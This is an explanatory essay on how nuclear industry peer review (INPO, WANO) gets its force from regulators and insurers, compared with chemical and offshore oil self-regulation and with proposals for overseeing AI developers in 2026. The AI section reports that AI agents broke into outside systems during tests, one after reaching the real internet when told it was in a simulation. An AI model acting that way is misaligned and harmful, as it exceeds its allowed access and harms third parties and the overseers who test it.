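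The EUR Association, through which European utilities try to influence the design of future plants, did suspend Rosenergoatom. It had less to lose than WANO, since it doesn't review working reactors. WANO's *Written resolution of World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2024) commits WANO to "ensuring that no member nuclear power station becomes isolated". WANO might respond differently to a company that refused inspectors, but this commitment would make it hard to threaten anyone with isolation.

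### Insurers and regulators outside the United States

An insurer in any country could ask an operator for its WANO report, as NEIL asked Philadelphia Electric for its INPO reports. The European Mutual Association for Nuclear Insurance (EMANI), based in Belgium, has good reasons to ask. It insures nuclear facilities against property damage and terrorism, and AM Best notes that it can call on its members for extra capital. It can also reduce what it owes if claims exceed its capital, so one member's accident could leave another with less than its full claim. AM Best describes EMANI's claims as infrequent, so EMANI can probably learn little from its own records about which plants are badly run.

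EMANI does not appear to have publicly linked its prices or conditions to WANO's reviews. It is unclear whether its liability counterpart, ELINI, uses the reviews.

Other insurers send their own engineers. American Nuclear Insurers, the US liability pool, surveys foreign plants. Its *Engineering for Safety* describes its inspections in the United States as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO. Engineers can judge a fire door or a pump themselves, but they would probably learn more from WANO about how managers behave.

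Splitting the insurance among several companies weakens the incentive to reward good reviews. In the earlier example, NEIL could afford to take $1.5 million a year off the premium of an operator that bought the safety measure. If four insurers each carried a quarter of the risk, each would save only $375,000 a year, and one that paid for the whole discount would lose money. The four could agree on common terms, as members of a pool can, or their reinsurers (the companies that insure the insurers) could demand them.

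WANO has weaker ties to regulators than INPO does. The IAEA describes WANO as having "no direct association with governments", whereas INPO works so closely with the NRC that they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety. WANO has had an agreement to exchange information with the IAEA since September 2012, but the IAEA can't fine an operator or close a plant for poor safety.

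A national regulator could presumably demand a WANO report from an operator it licenses. This would give the findings more force, but plant staff might then tell WANO's reviewers less. WANO would need agreements with about thirty regulators to get the protection that INPO's agreement with the NRC provides, and those regulators differ greatly in strength and independence from government.

### INPO and WANO compared

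The table sets out what each lever adds to a reviewer's finding. The entry on INPO's rating describes its practice in 2011.

| Lever | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | An accident could threaten every American plant | Strong just after an accident, but uneven between countries |
| Regulatory backstop | The NRC, under a standing agreement | Depends on each country's regulator |
| Accreditation | The NRC accepts it as evidence that training meets the law | Teams review training but do not accredit it |
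| Confidential rating | INPO's president tells the other chief executives | WANO tells the company's own chief executive |
| Insurance | NEIL uses the rating and expects membership | No known link |
| Escalating pressure | INPO can go to the directors and notify the NRC | Extra help; no published procedure for going further |
| Membership | Suspension could cost a company its insurance and then its licence | Suspension would mainly cut off help and information |

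Accreditation depends most on a regulator. WANO could set up a board to accredit training, but failing would carry no legal consequence unless the national regulator recognised the board's decisions. Insurance can put pressure on operators without a single insurer, provided that all the available insurers ask for the same review. The threat of suspension depends on a regulator that requires insurance and insurers that require membership. The United States has both, so suspension is much more threatening there.

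WANO could read its grades out to the chief executives in each region if its members agreed. But those members would have to trust one another with bad news, which is harder for companies whose governments are rivals or that compete to sell reactors abroad.

INPO's warnings achieved little at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant, which suggests that peer review depends heavily on the kinds of pressure WANO lacks. An operator with a weak regulator at home could ignore WANO for much longer.

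Comparing plants in WANO's Atlanta centre could help test whether the regulator matters. The centre's American and foreign plants all report the same data, INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier, but only the American ones answer to the NRC. If the American plants fixed similar findings much faster, that would be good evidence that the regulator matters, although differences in reactor design and money would complicate the comparison. Outsiders can't make this comparison because WANO keeps its review findings confidential.

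## Whether the levers made plants safer, and what happened when other industries copied them

American nuclear plants run far more reliably than they did when the utilities founded INPO. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no American nonmembers for comparison. Chemical companies and offshore oil drillers provide a rough substitute, since they also tried to police themselves, but with fewer sanctions and incentives.

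### The American record since 1980

Most of the figures below come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The institute lobbies for the industry, but it took the data from INPO, the NRC and other public sources.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns in a year, median | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) |
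| Share of maximum output that a plant could deliver, median | 62.7% (1980) | 91.1% (2000) |
| Unplanned shutdowns, whole industry | 285 (1988) | 44 (2018) |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | 1980s level | One-seventh of that (2018) |
| Reactors that needed only the NRC's basic inspections | About 75% (2000) | 100% (end of 2019) |

A sudden shutdown is a safety problem as well as a loss of income, because the crew has to keep the fuel cool with equipment that may not work. The Three Mile Island accident began with a sudden shutdown. Measuring from 1980 probably exaggerates the improvement, since plants were still making changes after that accident, but the improvement continued long afterwards. In 2018 American reactors produced a record 93.4 per cent of their maximum output.

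The weaker plants have improved too. INPO combines several measures into one index, and by about 2019 a plant at the 25th percentile scored higher than the median plant had in 2006. The closure of bad plants could produce the same pattern, but the averages of the NRC's indicators hardly changed when the institute left out the plants that had closed since 2000.

None of this measures the chance of a serious accident. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. But if the true rate were one meltdown in every 1,500 reactor-years, the industry would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The record makes a rate that high unlikely, but it can't show how much lower the true rate is. The institute also cites NRC risk models, which put the risk at a third to a seventh of its earlier level. Those models use the same kinds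 of data on shutdowns and equipment failures, so they are not an independent check.

### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

The Nuclear Energy Institute credits the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC, INPO, and the regulator's and industry's greater focus on the largest risks. Experience must also have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from INPO's, because INPO's job includes passing one plant's experience to the others.

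Electricity deregulation and the mergers that accompanied plant sales came too late to explain most of the fall in shutdowns. Yearly shutdowns across the industry had already dropped from 285 to 80 by 1998, when companies that compete on price had barely begun buying plants.

Owners also had a financial reason to improve. At the ordinary prices used earlier, raising a 1,000-megawatt reactor's output from 62.7 to 91.1 per cent of its maximum would be worth about $100 million a year. But under the price regulation of the 1980s, a utility kept much less of that gain, so money was probably a weaker motive when shutdowns were falling fastest.

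Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, examined what happened when that motive grew stronger, using the roughly half of American reactors that regulated utilities sold to independent power producers, mostly around 2001. The other half stayed under price regulation, so Hausman could compare the change at the sold reactors with the change at the rest. If, for example, unsafe events had fallen from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, Hausman would treat the fall of two at the unsold reactors as the national trend and attribute the additional fall of two at the sold reactors to the sale.

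The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious NRC enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman warns that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reductions are more striking because the sold reactors were also running more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the sales raised output by 10 percentage points.

Lei and Tsai (2019) then reworked the analysis of emergency shutdowns. After they corrected what they saw as problems with the data and method, the effect was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in the same journal (*Comment*, 2019). The safest reading is that competition did not make American plants less safe on average and may have made them a little safer. This should somewhat reassure anyone worried that owners will keep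 a possibly unsafe reactor running when power prices are high. An owner who sells at market prices also loses more when a neglected fault closes the plant for months.

The study can't measure INPO's effect, because the sold and unsold reactors all belonged to INPO. Hausman thinks the result depends on having a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant about to close permanently.

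*Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides separate evidence that regulation matters. It found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events, even after allowing for many other differences between them. INPO covered both the quickly and the slowly licensed plants, so its existence can't explain the gap. But the slowly licensed plants may have had something else that made them safer, such as a more careful builder.

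The only attempt to isolate INPO's effect seems to be the 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelling that Camacho cites, which attributed more time at full output and fewer shutdowns to INPO. Any such model depends on an assumption about how plants would have performed without INPO, which can't be tested because membership is universal.

In 2019 INPO's president, Robert Willard, told the Senate that the United States had the best-performing nuclear industry in the world on WANO's measures. Foreign operators also receive peer reviews, but few face pressure comparable to that of the NRC and NEIL combined. The levers could explain the American performance, but a simpler possible explanation is that American owners have money and decades of practice with the same reactors.

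INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, because it worked directly on training, shutdowns and radiation doses in the years when they improved most. Nobody can reliably measure that share.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nozzles in the lid had leaked, and boric acid from the cooling water had eaten through six inches of carbon steel, down to the stainless steel liner. The reactor had run for an unknown length of time with only that liner holding back the cooling water at that spot.

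According to Nuclear Engineering International, NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had been visible since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to spot it. FirstEnergy had not properly cleaned the acid deposits off the lid. In 2004 GAO called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American plant since Three Mile Island.

The NRC had also let FirstEnergy delay the shutdown for crack inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* praises the agency for acting quickly on the general problem of cracked nozzles. But it also says that in April 2002 the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was one of the best-performing plants in the country. The same day, the agency reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since 1979.

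INPO's evaluations of Davis-Besse from those years don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether its teams missed the deposits or reported them and failed to get them removed. Heavier sanctions would have made no difference if the teams missed the deposits, because INPO would have needed better inspections instead. But if the teams reported them, the levers failed even though all of them applied to the plant.

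An NRC task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force blamed the NRC, the plant's owner and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up relevant experience at other plants. Spreading such experience is one of INPO's main jobs, so part of this criticism must apply to INPO. A valve that stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977 could have warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

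FirstEnergy had strong financial reasons to keep the lid clean. The NRC fined it more than $5 million, according to the agency's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. That was at least four times the fine for Peach Bottom. The company also had to keep the reactor shut down until it had replaced the lid and changed the plant's safety culture. NEIL's standard insurance probably would not have paid for the lid, since the policies it sold to South Texas exclude corrosion. But large penalties do little to motivate managers who don't believe anything is wrong.

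It is unclear exactly what INPO changed as a result. INPO drew up a list of the attributes of a good safety culture, which George Felgate presented at a meeting recorded by the NRC, and by 2007 its teams were judging safety culture at every plant. Some of this work might have happened anyway.

Davis-Besse also makes the national figures less reassuring. A plant with a hole in its reactor lid could pass for one of the best in the country, so a low number of shutdowns is weak evidence against slow damage that nobody has looked for.

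### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The trade association for American chemical makers launched Responsible Care in October 1989. In surveys, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. The codes listed areas to work on but did not specify how much to achieve, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

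Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's directors described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry, and scored it on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They measured improvement by the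 change in this score each year.

Members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes. When King and Lenox instead looked at how firms changed after joining or leaving, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Few firms joined or left, so this test was weak. The study is good evidence that members improved no faster than non-members, and weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

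Total emissions show a similar pattern. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Dirtier companies were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox suspect that some joined to protect themselves with the programme's good name and then did little, at little risk because outsiders found it hard to tell members apart.

They contrast this with INPO, which had the NRC behind it, and suggest that self-regulation needs sanctions from well-informed outsiders. INPO has never expelled anyone either, so the threat of expulsion can't explain the difference by itself. But a utility that lost its INPO membership could also lose its insurance, whereas a chemical company would mainly have lost its membership in a trade association.

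Companies chose whether to join, so members' pollution might have followed a different trend anyway. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Their working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure makes Dow more likely to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member's plant without directly affecting that plant's emissions. Using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

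The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. An alternative method, which compared members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent. Even the smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

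This is the best evidence that self-regulation can work without formal sanctions, and accidents are closer than routine pollution to what INPO tries to prevent. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and gets into the newspapers, while most emissions harm other people and appear only in a government database. Members may have used the programme's advice where they already had a reason to.

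The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test the effect of adding independent checks.

| Study of certification | Plants | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | 821 | 1996 to 2010 | No detectable effect on emissions |
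| Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* | 1,136 | 1996 to 2010 | No significant effect on accidents |

Accidents are rare, so a modest effect on them could have gone unnoticed. But two studies both had disappointing results, which suggests that checking adds little unless companies that do badly face consequences. INPO's inspectors report to people who can embarrass a chief executive, raise an insurance premium or start a federal inspection. A certifier can refuse a certificate, but it isn't obvious that anyone outside the trade association would have minded much.

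The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says third parties audit nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, this decline can't be attributed to the programme.

Responsible Care may have been better at protecting reputations, since Barnett and King found that accidents did less damage to rivals' share prices after the programme began.

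### An INPO for offshore oil

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed eleven workers, recommended that oil companies create a safety institute based on INPO. In *Changing Business as Usual*, it gave three reasons to think the model would work in their industry. One company's disaster had put the whole industry's future at risk, as Three Mile Island had done for nuclear power. The companies could easily afford an institute, and they had experts whom no government could match.

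Because the government manages offshore oil and gas on the public's behalf, it could also refuse to lease a site to any company outside the institute, a lever it lacks over most industries. This would make membership nearly as hard to give up as INPO's, without needing an insurer.

The commission was less sure about other parts of the model. INPO's teams visited 66 fixed sites with a few familiar designs, while drilling rigs move between different kinds of rock and use changing technology. Oil companies range from global giants to small independents, and many keep their methods secret from competitors. The companies also feared that agreeing on safety practices could expose them to antitrust claims. Ellis, the former INPO president, adds that the utilities had a single strong leader in Bill Lee of Duke Power and made membership compulsory from the start.

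Insurance would also have been a weaker lever. Federal law capped an offshore company's liability for damages at $75 million in most cases, not counting the cost of removing the oil. The largest companies could cover their own losses, so insurers had little influence over them. Small companies depended on insurers but said they couldn't afford the premiums that would come with a much higher cap.

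The commission considered a strong regulator essential. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in culture and regulation. It also gave two examples of voluntary programmes that replaced regulation and failed. One let investment banks assess their own risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it in 2008 after Bear Stearns and others misjudged the housing market. The other let electric utilities manage their own coal ash, until a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

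The commission insisted that the new institute stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group. The API also wrote the industry's technical standards, and some oil executives told the commission that these had sunk to the "lowest common denominator" that nearly every company could meet. The API had spent years resisting a federal rule requiring companies to have a complete safety management system. The government adopted the rule only after the blowout.

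The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011. The center focuses on auditing safety management systems and sharing lessons. It doesn't appear to grade companies in front of one another's chief executives, as INPO does, or to have an insurer that requires membership. No study seems to have compared its members with other drillers, as researchers did with chemical companies, so its effect on safety is unknown.

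### Why these cases can't rank the levers

The chemical and oil cases support the view that findings need consequences behind them, though the accident results are an exception. The cases can't show which consequence matters most, because Responsible Care lacked INPO's inspections, ratings, mutual insurer and close link to a regulator all at once. If it had added one of these and improved, that would have been some evidence for that lever. The only one it added was an outside check, which made no measurable difference by itself. The other levers might still need an outside check to work, since a rating, for example, is worthless if companies grade themselves.

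The nuclear industry's own history doesn't show the separate effect of each lever either, because most of them began within a few years of each other. NEIL was asking for INPO's reports by 1984, the NRC endorsed accreditation in 1985, and INPO was grading plants by then.

The NRC's inspection cuts of 2026 may come closer to a proper test, because they weaken one lever and leave most of the others unchanged. INPO could compare how quickly plants fixed similar findings before and after the cuts. If fixes slowed most in areas where federal inspectors had withdrawn, such as engineering, that would be good evidence of how much INPO had depended on the NRC.

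## Shared fate and the threat of regulation among AI developers

American utilities set up INPO because they feared an accident at another utility and the government's reaction to it. By late 2026, companies training the most capable AI models had some reason to fear both. Governments had blocked individual models and questioned individual companies about their failures, but no failure had yet harmed the whole industry much.

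### Does one developer's accident hurt the others?

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a rare, catastrophic AI accident would damage every developer, much as Three Mile Island damaged every utility. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance. The company did not fund the research, but it could gain from the compulsory cover the article recommends.

The argument depends on how well outsiders can judge each developer. People who use chatbots can compare their everyday reliability fairly well, because reviewers publish tests of how often each one makes things up. A developer with an unreliable chatbot therefore loses its own customers. Outsiders have much less evidence for judging whether a developer's next model could help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control. After such a disaster, they would probably blame the whole industry. Trout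 thinks that, at worst, the industry could collapse into a new "AI winter" and take a generation to rebuild trust.

Each developer would then gain from its rivals' caution but have a reason to skimp on its own. Trout adds a second problem, the "unilateralist's curse", which would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good. Suppose five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). With twelve developers it is 46 per cent. If each release also needed the agreement of one equally fallible rival, the chance for five developers would fall to about 1 per cent. Real developers use similar tests and would tend to make the same mistakes, so a rival's check would help less than that.

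Shared fate can also lead companies to hide problems. After the 1979 accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout recounts that other nuclear owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

The contrary view is that a rival's failure is good for business. A household in the 1980s couldn't switch to another utility's reactor, but a company that stops trusting one AI model can switch to another. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how this competition discourages caution. A developer that spends more on safety will release its models later, lose customers and perhaps lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. Thomas gives the example of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, saying it dropped a safety guarantee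 because it saw little sense in keeping one on its own "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the earlier formula, S was the loss to each firm that did nothing wrong. For AI developers it has two parts:

S = B − G

where B is what the firm loses in the public and political backlash, and G is what it gains from customers who leave the developer that had the accident. In an invented example, $10 billion of business leaves that developer and four rivals share half of it equally, so each gains $1.25 billion. A breach that leads only to bad headlines costs the rivals far less than that, so they come out ahead. They lose only if the backlash costs each of them more than $1.25 billion, perhaps because governments hold up everybody's models for months.

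Both views can therefore be right, for accidents of different sizes. This is a problem for an association that wants to police small failures before they lead to large ones, because a small failure may help the other members.

### How people reacted to the break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into outside systems during tests. OpenAI said in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In a September assessment, Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during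 tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

None of this was nearly as serious as Three Mile Island, so it tests shared fate only for fairly small accidents. The table lists the official and legal reactions alongside two actions from June that had other causes.

| Action in 2026 | Main concern | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's lawsuit, June | Harm to ChatGPT's users | OpenAI |
| US export-control order, June | Anthropic's most powerful models | Anthropic |
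| EU requests for information, October | Break-ins during tests | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November | Break-ins and wider dangers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit |
| Possible EU investigations, from December | Break-ins during tests | OpenAI and Anthropic |

The European Commission has so far treated the break-ins as the fault of particular companies. Its AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies, and that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Meta and Google don't appear to be part of these inquiries, though both had confirmed their own incidents by September. The Commission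 may have considered those incidents less serious, or it may have asked questions that are not public.

The inquiries could still affect all developers. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as the first real test of the rules. If the Commission establishes that a developer can break the law by assessing risks badly during internal research, every developer that sells in Europe will have to take more care over its tests.

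The November lawsuit is the clearest sign of shared fate. Four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. One of the nonprofits is Public Citizen, whose earlier lawsuit led to the NRC's training rule. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names all five developers, including SpaceX's AI unit, which doesn't appear to have disclosed a break-in like the others'.

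The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also quote the companies' executives on the dangers, so a frank warning from one chief executive can now become evidence against all five companies. If the plaintiffs won, the effect would resemble closing every nuclear plant.

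But anyone can file a lawsuit, and campaigners who want to stop the technology have good reason to sue all its main developers together. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes one such suit the day after it was filed, when no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. People who claim that a product hurt them have reason to sue only the company behind it. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), for instance, describes a suit in which the state alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings.

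Customers' reactions are harder to judge. Barnett and King used share prices to measure the spillover between chemical companies, but in July OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares, and Google and Meta earn so much from advertising that an AI incident might barely affect their share prices. Hugging Face's response to an autonomous cyberattack doesn't fit either theory neatly. The company said it had used a Chinese model to fight off the attack because the safeguards on American models hampered its defence, according to a Fortune story listed in Kahn (2026), *A FINRA for AI?*. If other customers feel the same way, careful developers could lose business because of their precautions.

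The developers have acted together in public at least once since the incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused the companies of fighting safeguards at the same time. The letter called for government investment and collaboration, which falls far short of the utilities' decision to inspect one another.

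The reactions so far suggest that AI developers share a fate only weakly, and mostly through governments and courts. Penalties aimed at one company may be more useful to peer reviewers than shared fate, because they give that company a reason to fix its faults.

### What governments can already do

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, or about 11 days' worth. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web, and for a large developer that could cost much more than the fine.

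The United States has no comparable law, but its government has acted faster. In June it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If those models brought in more than about 63 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, the freeze interrupted more revenue than the largest European fine would take. The actual loss was probably smaller, because some customers could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime.

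The order also changed a rival's behaviour. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners vetted by the government, and released it publicly after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. This is better evidence of shared fate than the lawsuit, because a second company restricted its launch after the government acted against the first.

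A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to a Lawfare article on what it calls a "de facto" licensing system. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, reports that by August the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. Three states had also passed laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026) describes another state law, signed in May, that protects whistleblowers who work on the most advanced models. Such employees could reveal problems that inspectors miss, as workers at Peach Bottom did.

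The American threat is severe, but it gives developers little reason to act on peer reviewers' findings if they don't know what triggers it. A nuclear manager who fixes a badly maintained pump knows that NRC inspectors are then less likely to find a violation. An AI developer that fixes a fault found by its peers can't tell whether this makes the government any less likely to act against its next release, so hiring a lobbyist may help it more. The Commerce Department could change this by publishing its criteria, or by promising faster decisions to developers that have dealt with their reviewers' findings.

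### A private regulator modelled on FINRA

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a watchdog for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

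Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to sell a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year. The body doesn't appear to have started work by early December.

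FINRA has enforcement powers that INPO lacks. Thomas explains that every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and that FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or bar it from the business. INPO depends on NEIL and the NRC to give an expulsion consequences, whereas FINRA can put a broker out of work on its own. Thomas imagines a similar body for AI. A model that scored too high on a test of biological risk would have to undergo more tests, and if the developer released it without completing them, the body could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law.

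None of that force exists while participation is voluntary. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset" because it would mark a company as one of the leaders. Prestige may persuade developers to submit models, but it gives them little reason to delay releasing a model that does badly. In July, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's readers that there should be independent audits and a clear path from voluntary to compulsory rules.

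Legal power does not guarantee tough enforcement either. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consulting firm SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. INPO, by contrast, has got results without fining anyone, partly because its members' chief executives have to face one another.

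Outside evaluators' limited access to the models is another weakness. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that evaluators now get access at each developer's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They would make developers commit to both funding and access for several years, including access to models used only inside the company. They also want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, because companies that pay for their own assessment may expect a lenient one, a suspicion that INPO also faces.

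### Will Washington follow through?

A FINRA for AI had unusually broad support in July. According to Kahn, those who praised it to some degree included the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI, President Trump's former AI chief David Sacks, and Elon Musk. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that the White House was reviewing it.

Other proposals would give the government itself more power. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. He had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. In November, he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to stop risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would also have to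 wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks dismissed this plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

ARI's plan comes closest to the NRC's power to close a plant. The government could order a developer to halt work on a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. Each developer's published framework would state the conditions for stopping, so a company would know in advance which findings could block a release.

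Any of this would be hard to turn into law soon. Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails, and in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The Democrats, who won Congress that month and take control in January, want rules for AI. They can hold hearings, but they need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass a law.

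The government also has few people ready to enforce one. The director of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had already replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. The NRC's threats to utilities were credible partly because it had inspectors at every plant.

AI developers ask for federal rules, which makes such rules harder to use as a threat. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, for instance, says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. But a company can want rules in general and still fear the ones Congress might write after an accident. No government has used that fear by setting AI developers a deadline and a stated penalty, as the NRC did for the nuclear industry with its training rule in 1985.

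A threat to close the whole industry would be hard to believe. Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as vital to the economy or national security, so the government might rescue developers after a disaster instead of shutting them down. A threat to close one developer is easier to believe, because its rivals can serve its customers in the meantime. The freeze on Anthropic's models also showed how quickly an administration that disliked regulation could change course when a model frightened it.

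An American developer must take seriously the risk of a sudden order against one of its models, and a European fine is possible within the next few years. It has much less reason to expect a regulator that regularly checks its safety work and would notice if it failed to act on its peers' findings. That kind of oversight is the part of the NRC's role that helps INPO most.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about what an association could do. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power for AI groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own safety body. They conclude that voluntary programmes can reduce risks by using the companies' expertise without burdening them too heavily. But two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, and both of the industries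 they studied have regulators that can stop a company from operating. The success of voluntary programmes in those industries is therefore weak evidence about how an association would do with little government behind it. The chemical industry is probably a better guide to that situation.

### A few companies to watch, and others out of reach

One advantage AI has over nuclear power in 1979 is that very few companies work at the frontier. Thomas expects an AI version of FINRA to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's more than 3,000, among whom a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could go unnoticed. The drawback is that each member would have a great deal of political influence.

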